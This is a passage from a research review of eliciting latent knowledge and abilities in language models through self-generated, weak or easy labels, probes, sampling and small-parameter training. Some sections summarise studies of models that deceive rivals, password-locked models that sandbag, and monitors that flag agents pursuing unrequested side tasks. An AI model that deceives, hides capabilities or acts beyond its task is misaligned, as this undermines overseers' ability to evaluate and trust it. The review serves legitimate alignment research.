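Without labels to determine how each probe should vote, Canavan and colleagues added the probes to the ensemble one at a time. A new probe got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and otherwise −1, which reverses its answers. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out, but it also means that the ensemble follows whatever most of them have in common, which needn't be truth.

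The second remedy added labelled data from an easy task, comparing numbers. One version trained a probe on both the CCS loss for the hard examples and golden labels for the number comparisons. Another used the probes' performance on the number comparisons to set their weights in an ensemble, giving a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. On LIAR, only ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning, and they didn't solve the similar problem with news comments. On the malicious commands, the combined methods did worse with unbalanced data than the larger model's easy-to-hard probe alone. Neither remedy fixed the scores on political opinions.

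Labels on an easy task can rule out a false cue only if the cue and the truth disagree on some of that task's examples. Statements about which number is larger have no political leaning, so training on them can't teach a probe to ignore political leaning. Two studies from September 2026 show how much this matters, even for probes trained entirely on golden labels. One of them, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), examines models that answer allies truthfully and deceive rivals. With allies, the true answer was always the answer the model was supposed to give. A probe trained on these cases scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, which means it almost always ranked false answers above true ones. When the training data included labelled examples from both allies and rivals, the score was 1.000.

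*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found a similar confusion between truth and compliance with instructions in some existing probes. A probe trained on examples where the instructions conflicted with the truth scored at least 0.900 in all the main comparisons across three models. In both studies, the researchers had to know which concept could be mistaken for truth before they could build training data that separated the two.

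Adjusting the activations directly worked no better than the main remedies. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and subtracting the averages within each cluster to remove a distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues applied this method to the maths problems with a professor's opinion, and it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA.

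Canavan and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models on self-generated labels or test training on a weaker model's labels. They used bootstrapped prompting as a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute, so ICM might not fail in the same places. They mention that zero-shot labels could be used to rebalance a training set, though a salient false cue might corrupt those labels too. Some of the data are also artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics, where the two sources look so different that a method can separate them without regard to truth. The experiments also didn't test models that interfere with the method.

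### Failures that give no sign

In all these experiments, the researchers noticed the failures because they had golden labels. A developer who uses self-labelling for a task that people can't judge won't have such labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways humans would miss. The method would flag some systems whether or not it had found the right concept.

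A method's own score wouldn't reveal the mistake. CCS can reach zero loss on any yes-or-no feature, and labels that follow political leaning may predict one another better than labels that follow the facts. The majority-vote reward has the same weakness, since it kept rising while accuracy fell. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than expected from their accuracies, and that both made the same mistake in the test with Alice's stated opinion.

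Even the published scores depend a little on golden labels. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so someone without labels could pick the wrong direction and get every answer backwards. Burns and colleagues reported whichever direction was more accurate, though they also describe a way to work out the direction without labels in principle. Canavan and colleagues also reported the more accurate direction for their unsupervised probes, and they chose the layer of the network where CCS worked best on the original maths problems.

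Developers can still catch a method that has settled on political leaning by comparing its labels with trusted ones for even a small random sample of the real task. If nobody can supply trusted labels, developers can plant a harmless feature, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and see whether the method follows it. This can show that a method is easily distracted, but a method that passes could still follow a feature that nobody thought to plant. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in use, and warn that a method could pass all of their tests and still fail on a real task for some other reason.

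## Measurements of whether the ability was already there

A rise in accuracy doesn't show whether training taught an ability or only brought it out, so researchers look for the ability in the model before that training. They give the model many attempts, select among its outputs more carefully, or train so few of its parameters that they can store little new information. They also hide a known ability in a model and test which methods recover it. Most of these studies train on correct answers, not on self-generated labels. If even correct answers mostly bring out existing abilities, a model's own answers are unlikely to do more.

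### One attempt or many

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Researchers average pass@k over the problems in a benchmark, and which model scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the second model leads by 40% to 10%. With 16 attempts, it still scores 40%, but the first scores 81%.

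*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama base models with copies trained on rewards for correct answers. The trained copies did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Results were similar for programming and visual maths.

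They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ones. They also tested a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its much stronger R1 model. It scored well above the base model at every k they tried, presumably because R1's reasoning added information from outside the model.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k at large k counts lucky guesses as ability, especially when the answers are numbers from a small range. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school maths problems and for five of six AIME problems. Guessing also can't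 explain the programming results, since a guessed program would almost never pass its tests.

They also did a weaker check, measuring the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. Perplexity is 1 for perfectly predictable text and higher for surprising text. The responses were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical ones. But the check covered only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so a response can have low perplexity and still contain a step that the base model would almost never take. For example, if 999 tokens have a probability of 95% each and one crucial token has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is 1.07, compared with 1.05 if all 1,000 tokens had a probability of 95%.

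### Gains that the average hides

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities while its average pass@256 falls. Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's chance of solving the problem on each attempt is roughly 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise it further, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can stop the model from solving other problems. In the paper's run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from five to twenty passes through the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

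They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of problems that the base model could solve became unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

This shows that a falling average doesn't rule out new abilities, but it is only modest evidence that the model gained any. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems occasionally. When all eight answers are wrong, training has no correct answer to reinforce and can only make the wrong ones less likely, which probably favours other answers the model could already produce. The gains were also small. The full method,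 which concentrates on such problems, changed pass@256 by less than half a point on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 by ten points, which is only three problems.

Another reply is that most training runs are too short. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), accuracy became hard to improve after several hundred steps, possibly because the base models explored too little. ProRL, a 2025 study of much longer runs, is the usual counterexample. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites it as evidence that prolonged training can uncover behaviour that extensive sampling from the base model does not reveal.

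*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found some support for both sides. Formatting changed first, and about 86% of the total change in the internal features it tracked happened within 50 steps. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. But 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model solved only after training were already within the base model's reach. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and solved them 23.5% of the time on a single sampled attempt.

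### Combining skills

Pass@k can also make an improvement in an old skill look like a new skill. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 1%. If training raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes an argument of this kind and counts the result as a new capability, because the complete path was missing before. It could as easily be called sharpening, because the model already had some ability at each step and training made it more reliable.

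Studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can, if the model has the separate skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five calculations only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate maths skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both.

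Models learn to combine skills better when they train on problems that require it. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with four billion parameters scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown number puzzles. The models then solved problems that needed arrangements of operations they hadn't seen in training, though some arrangements stayed difficult. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills carried over less well to combinations. Reinforcement learning seems to extend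 a model's existing tendency to combine skills more easily than it creates one.

Whether training succeeds also depends on the reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model produced a target film quotation about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only an exact match earned a reward, but the success rate rose to nearly 50% when the reward measured how close each attempt was to the target. However, that reward gives the model a lot of information about the right answer, which a model training on its own labels doesn't get.

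### Where the disagreement stands

A February 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the question fundamental and unresolved. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on the base model. Qu proposes measuring, before training, whether a feasible number of samples includes complete solutions and whether the model can carry out each step separately. If complete solutions turn up, training can amplify them. If the model can do only the separate steps, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't do the steps either, it has to learn those first.

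Qu tested this framework only on artificial tasks with three small models, but it explains much of the conflict. Yue and colleagues mostly used benchmarks where base models sometimes produce complete solutions, whereas the studies of combined skills chose tasks where base models rarely do. Most self-training studies use school or competition maths, where the evidence favours surfacing. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports surfacing, because it found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not how the model internally represented arithmetic errors.

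### Better answers from sampling alone

If training mainly sharpens a model's distribution, sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution should give similar gains without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each response with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the whole response. The experiments mostly used α = 4.

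Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of producing the one response that starts with token A, and a 20% chance of producing each of three responses that start with token B. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it starts with A 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling gives A the same weight but gives B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it starts with A only 31% of the time. Power sampling favours a first token that leads to one very likely response over a token that leads to several less likely ones.

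Nobody can compute p^α for every possible response, so Karan and Du use an approximate method:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler keeps or rejects the rewrite, depending on how probable both versions are.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and the process repeats.

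If the ordinary model generates the rewrites and each is the same length as the text it replaces, the sampler keeps a rewrite with probability equal to the smaller of 1 and (p of new text / p of old text)^(α−1). With α = 4, it keeps a rewrite that is half as probable as the old text one time in eight. Karan and Du generated the rewrites at a low temperature, so the formula needs an extra correction.

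The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The reinforcement learning runs used only maths problems with known answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | Phi-3.5-mini, maths | Phi-3.5-mini, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
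| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on maths and did better on code. It also kept the answers varied. With more than one attempt per problem, it beat the trained model, and with many attempts it matched the base model. It uses about nine times as many tokens per answer.

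Sampling leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model must already have had whatever produced these gains, which could include tidier formatting as well as better reasoning. A low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points the Qwen model gained on maths, and the model had partly memorised MATH-500. Sampling's 60-point lead over reinforcement learning on code with Phi is weak evidence of how well sampling works, because the reinforcement learning run made Phi worse at code.

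Only a few choices in each response may matter. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at scattered points where the model is uncertain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that setting the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring its performance close to that of the same model after reinforcement learning.

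### Training a handful of parameters

Changing only a few of a model's parameters can't store much new knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured how much of the benefit of fine-tuning remains under this limit. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny share of a model with billions.

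At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of plain text. That is far too little to store a large body of facts or worked methods, so the update presumably makes the model use something it already has. Donoway and colleagues illustrate how little information this can take with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which the reply could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". The model can already produce all three, and one example is enough to show which kind of reply is wanted.

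In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, in a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers.

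Much of the 15-point gain may depend on the prompt or on how the checker reads answers, because the starting score is higher elsewhere in the same paper. There, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure taken from another team's evaluation, and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Harder benchmarks give better evidence. The average score across six benchmarks, including GSM8K, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full training.

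A small update could also have other explanations. Donoway and colleagues note that models learn an answer format quickly and from little information, so half of a performance gap could come mostly from format. They recommend scoring only the answer itself. In Morris and colleagues' method, changing only thirteen numbers can change the network a lot, because each one shifts many weights at once along fixed directions. A few bytes might be enough to encode a short new routine, such as applying one known skill to the output of another, which some researchers would call a new ability. The results vary by model, with Llama models needing about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues tested only maths.

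### Abilities behind a password

With ordinary models, nobody knows for certain which abilities are hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For code, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated one with a billion parameters. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the model's score with its score when given the password.

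On tasks with long answers, such as maths and programming, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries less information. Demonstrations in one subject often recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less than good ones, however many the researchers used.

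Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and no demonstrations. This recovered most of the performance on code, but the result depended on how good the model's answers were without the password. On competition maths, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of weak answers, training recovered nothing.

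Pass@k would miss such an ability too. A locked model could fail 256 times on a problem it solves easily with the password. A high pass@k is evidence that an ability exists, provided the successes aren't guesses, but a pass@k of zero doesn't show that the ability is absent.

Self-labelling should have even more trouble bringing out a locked model's ability than reinforcement learning with correct answers. If the model rarely gives its strong answer, a majority vote will reward the weak one even when the samples include both. Labels that the model generates itself would mostly copy the weak model's answers, and they could still be perfectly consistent with one another. Greenblatt and colleagues tested something close to self-training by fine-tuning locked models on the weak model's answers. Surprisingly, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so such training may bring out a little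 of the hidden ability.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these, because the researchers had specifically trained the strong behaviour, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. In an experiment with tiny models, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the lock was present from the start of training as when it was added by fine-tuning.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the lock harder to bypass with a method based on circuit-breaking, which interferes with a model's internal representations. Prompting still revealed the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning revealed it for writing code. Adjusting the activations directly failed even on the multiple-choice questions. The paper recommends fine-tuning for capability evaluations wherever possible. That is difficult on tasks where a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the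 people who would write the demonstrations, which are also the tasks for which developers most want self-generated labels.

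## Experiments on gains beyond the training questions

Light training on a problem can easily bring out a solution the model could already produce. It is less obvious why training on some problems should improve answers to others, especially when nobody has corrected the training answers. There are four main explanations, and several can be true of the same experiment, but a different kind of result would count against each.

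| Explanation | Why gains spread | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognition | The labels show the model which task it faces, and it already knows how to do that task on other questions | Large gains at something the model's earlier training gave it no basis for |
| Shared habit | Training changes a habit that the model uses on every question, such as how decisively it answers | Gains that vanish when the labels are wrong, or that stay within closely related tasks |
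| Stepping stones | Problems the model has just learned to solve become training examples for slightly harder ones | One large jump that works as well as many small steps |
| Errors that stay local | Correct labels follow a common rule and wrong ones don't, so only the rule carries over to new questions | Models that learn and spread errors as readily as correct answers |

### Training on wrong answers

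He et al. trained their 1.7-billion-parameter base model on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. On all six problems, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, so training made the model more confident in its mistakes. They also tracked the model's greedy answers to two problems outside the training set, and both went from wrong to right during training.

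Six mostly wrong answers are unlikely to have taught the model how to solve two other problems, so the most natural explanation is a habit that applies across problems. He and colleagues suggest that training on one problem also sharpens the model's answers to others, which helps wherever its confidence already matches correctness. The two test problems fit this account well, as they are the same two whose greedy answers became right in the earlier experiment on 25 separate problems. Their highest-reward responses were usually correct, so training on any problem could correct their greedy answers by making the model favour probable responses in general.

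That push can't just be a lower temperature, because lowering the temperature doesn't change greedy answers. Training must have made the model more likely to produce responses that are probable as a whole, as power sampling does, or changed something else about how it writes solutions.

Both test problems were ready to improve, so the experiment shows that gains can spread from wrong answers but not how often they do. Direct training had turned one of the 25 greedy answers from right to wrong. If general sharpening is the cause, training on the six problems might well have made that answer wrong too, but the test didn't include that problem. A run with random rewards would have helped show whether the confidence reward mattered.

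A second experiment used 32 problems with majority-vote rewards. For each candidate problem, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses, and they kept the problems where the most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of responses. Each vote during training used eight responses. The majority answer was correct for one or two problems at a few early steps, and for none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

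This is evidence against any explanation that needs correct labels, at least for gains of this kind. The result resembles the 24-point gain that Shao and colleagues got by rewarding a Qwen maths model for wrong answers, where much of the effect came from better use of habits the model already had. Something similar probably happened here, since a response could count towards the majority only if a program could read its final answer. A shared habit can also do harm, for example when a preference for one answer spreads to every problem and training collapses.

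### One-token labels and longer answers

Gains can also spread from one output mode to another. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained classifiers to flag harmful requests from users or dangerous actions by AI agents. They used Qwen3-8B, a chat model that can either answer at once or reason in writing first. They fine-tuned it to read a transcript and a list of criteria and reply with a single token, 1 or 0. Training on one-token labels for cyber harm raised the model's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned before answering, although the training data contained no reasoning.

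They then used this effect to train without true labels:

1. The model reasons about each transcript and labels it.
2. The researchers fine-tune the model to give the same labels in a single token, without reasoning.
3. The improved model labels the transcripts again, and the process repeats.

After five rounds, the model performed nearly as well as one trained on true labels, both with and without reasoning. The loop works because the model labels better when it reasons first, and one-token training improves the reasoned labels for the next round. This is much more direct evidence that gains spread between output modes than the Claude assistant from the ICM study, which needed its own reinforcement learning run. But Qwen3-8B had already learned to follow instructions, and the prompts described in detail what to look for, so the right concept was unusually salient.

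To see what had changed, Martin and Roger looked at transcripts in which an AI agent did something nobody had asked for. The untrained model noticed many of these side tasks in only some of its eight attempts. After training on true labels, it noticed them in nearly all eight, and it was more likely to give a high suspicion score when it did. Scores for harmless transcripts rose only slightly, so the model hadn't just become more suspicious of everything. It could already spot the side tasks and began to do so consistently, as task recognition would predict.

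Transfer between tasks also supports task recognition, though not completely. Training on conversations about cyber harm improved results on agent transcripts 75% as much as training on the transcripts themselves. Training on film reviews labelled by sentiment helped much less, although a general habit, such as committing firmly to 1 or 0, should have carried over from either training set. Film reviews helped surprisingly well on another test, which involved finding hidden maths in a model's reasoning about biology. Martin and Roger attribute part of this to the untrained model's poorly calibrated scores, so a change in general habits may have played some role in that result.

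After training on cyber harm, the model flagged conversations about chemical weapons and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyber attacks. When a new prompt asked whether the user was French, a question the model had answered correctly before training, it still answered yes for the kinds of harmful conversation it had seen in training. The model had apparently inferred a task from the examples, roughly "is this harmful?", and stopped following the prompt closely. This kind of inference lets the gains extend to agent transcripts, but it can also make the model apply the learned task when the prompt asks something else. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

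The gains also extended to written summaries. Models trained on agent transcripts mentioned the unrequested action more often when summarising a transcript. Models trained on cyber harm mentioned it no more often than before but more often described it as suspicious. Training on this related task seems to have changed how the models judged the action without making them better at noticing it. In preliminary tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, one-token training had only a small and inconsistent effect on answers given after reasoning.

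### Labels from a weaker model

If labels mainly tell a model which task it faces, even a much weaker model might be able to supply them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on golden labels, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a large base model on those labels. A second copy of the large model, trained on golden labels, provided a ceiling. They measured

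performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, a base version of GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Students usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred.

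Several findings fit task recognition. On many benchmarks, prompting the largest models with five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on golden labels, so the knowledge wasn't hard to bring out. For the ChatGPT comparisons, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. They did this to make the task more salient, and it raised the recovered share by roughly 10 to 20 points.

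A large model may do well on these benchmarks because its pretraining text contained similar questions with answers. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with images. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a newer network that had learned from images without any labels. A simple classifier trained on the newer network's activations reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for one trained on true labels. A model can therefore become more accurate than its labeller without having seen the task's labels before, as long as its earlier training gave it features that separate the classes.

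*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models the same idea mathematically. It assumes that the strong model learned the features relevant to each task in pretraining, and analyses how training on a weak model's outputs brings them out. Because it assumes this prior knowledge, the paper shows how elicitation could produce these gains but can't show that it does so in a real model.

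### From easy questions to hard ones

A model's own labels are most reliable on easy questions, so it matters whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones. If labels only identify the task, easy examples should work about as well as hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with golden labels, mainly on the base model Llama 2 70B. For school science questions, one definition of "easy" was grades three to five and of "hard" grade eight. For university subjects, easy questions came from high school and hard ones from college. They measured

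supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three scores are for hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the training data, and "unsupervised" is the zero-shot score. Easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, across four benchmarks and several ways of defining difficulty. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data brings out latent knowledge and skills regardless of how hard the question is. In support of this, the effect appeared even with ten or fewer examples in a prompt, which is far too few to teach a model college physics.

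The measure can make small gains look large, though. If a model scores 50% zero-shot, 54% after training on hard questions and 53% after training on easy ones, training on easy questions recovers 75% of the gap but adds only three percentage points.

A later study is much less optimistic. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how hard they are for language models, using the published results of thousands of models on six benchmarks. They fitted a standard formula from educational testing:

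P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher than the difficulty. The researchers split each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group with golden labels, and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

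Gains were largest on groups of questions similar in difficulty to the training group. They shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up below their zero-shot accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on groups of similar difficulty but soon got worse in the harder half. Training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

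Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated transfer because they relied on human measures of difficulty. School grade, question length and expert ratings had little or no relation to how hard questions were for models, and the strongest correlation for any such measure was 0.56. Questions that people find easy therefore include many that are hard for models. This probably explains part of the difference in results, but Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on model performance and still found strong transfer.

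The two studies also judge training on easy data against different baselines, so the same three-point gain can count as a success in one and a weak result in the other. Hase and colleagues compare it with training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compare it with no training. On ARC, a school science benchmark used in both studies, Kordi and colleagues saw almost no gain from any group.

The models also differed. A base model may need examples to recognise that it should answer an exam question, while a chat model usually does so without them. For chat models, fine-tuning on one narrow group may add little beyond the habits that suit that group. For GSM8K, each group had only about 130 problems, and the models trained on them five times. Task recognition can explain why easy examples help a base model with hard questions, but not why they would make a chat model worse at them.

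Gains were similarly limited in chess. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct first moves of easy puzzles, using difficulty ratings based on human players' results. The models improved on average and often did better on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but they did no better than before on the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or above.

### One digit at a time

If training improves a model only on questions slightly beyond those it trained on, repeating the process might still extend the gains much further. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, using small transformers, the type of network that language models use. Their main model had 14 million parameters, which started at random values, so it had no pretraining.

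Its simplest arithmetic task was addition with all numbers written backwards, so that 85513 + 68719 = 154232 becomes 31558 + 91786 = 232451. Each digit of the answer then depends only on two digits and a carry. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train the model on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits.
2. Have it solve 50,000 new sums of 17-digit numbers, and treat its answers as correct.
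3. Train it further on the old and new sums together, drawing half of the examples from the newest set.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The first training stage taught the model to add only short numbers. The model eventually added numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly, although it had never been given a correct answer for numbers longer than 16 digits. In a similar experiment, a model that began by copying strings of up to ten digits learned to copy strings of more than 120.

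The stepping-stone explanation fits these results best. A model trained on sums of one length could already solve slightly longer ones, and training on its answers to those prepared it for the next length. The number of digits it could handle beyond its training data also grew over the rounds, so the model seems to have been learning a more general rule rather than learning each length separately. Lee and colleagues also found that pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters progressed faster than the small model.

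Each round has to be nearly perfect, because if accuracy fell by 1% with each added digit, it would drop to 43% after the 84 rounds from 16 digits to 100. When training actually fails, wrong answers in one round make the next round's answers worse, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. With addition written in the usual direction, which is harder for transformers, accuracy collapsed within a few rounds.

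The researchers prevented this with a simple filter. Wrong answers to long sums were often too short, so they discarded answers clearly shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, a model that started with ten-digit sums stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

Multiplication needed a stronger filter. The model wrote out intermediate steps and began with numbers of up to five digits. Without filtering, it reached only 13.7% on six-by-six-digit problems after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On five-by-six-digit problems, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. Four models rarely make the same mistake because a product has so many possible wrong values. With both filters, the models were almost perfect up to nine by nine digits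 after 31 rounds.

On a maze task, the models had to find the shortest path between two points. They started with paths of up to nine moves and progressed to 30 when three models had to agree on an answer. Filtering by agreement worked almost as well as filtering with a program that checked whether each move was legal and whether the path ended in the right place.

These results are also evidence against a shared habit being the main cause here. A model could learn a habit such as answering more decisively without accurate labels, but the gains disappeared when too many labels were wrong. The difference from He and colleagues' result with 32 problems makes sense, because a pretrained model can gain a lot from a better habit, while a small transformer needs a working method to multiply longer numbers.

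The approach depends on two conditions that are hard to meet outside arithmetic. First, the model must already solve some problems slightly harder than those it was trained on. It couldn't do this for multiplication without writing intermediate steps, so it couldn't improve by training on its own answers. Second, someone must be able to order the problems by difficulty, which is simple for sums but not for research questions. Lee and colleagues reached ten-by-ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41 by adding several problem sizes at once, but they used test accuracy to decide which sizes were safe to add, and measuring accuracy requires known correct answers.

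### Chains of models

Weaker models can also train stronger ones in small steps. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, where students trained by a slightly weaker supervisor recovered over 40% of the performance gap, but those trained by a very weak one recovered almost none. They had the smallest model label puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student under this method, but levelled off when the smallest model supervised the student directly.

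The chain brought only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none on the ChatGPT comparisons. On those tasks, a larger distance between supervisor and student hadn't reduced the recovered share, so intermediate steps had little to fix. The steps therefore help where the student can learn from a slightly weaker model but not from a much weaker one, and they don't explain weak-to-strong gains in general.

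Better filtering may make chains more widely useful. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network uses the weak model's activations to predict whether each of the weak model's labels is correct. In general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, strong models trained only on the trusted labels matched, and sometimes beat, models trained on true labels. When each student became the next teacher, the gains added up. The small network presumably has to learn from labels whose correctness is known, so the method still needs outside supervision.

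### Which errors spread

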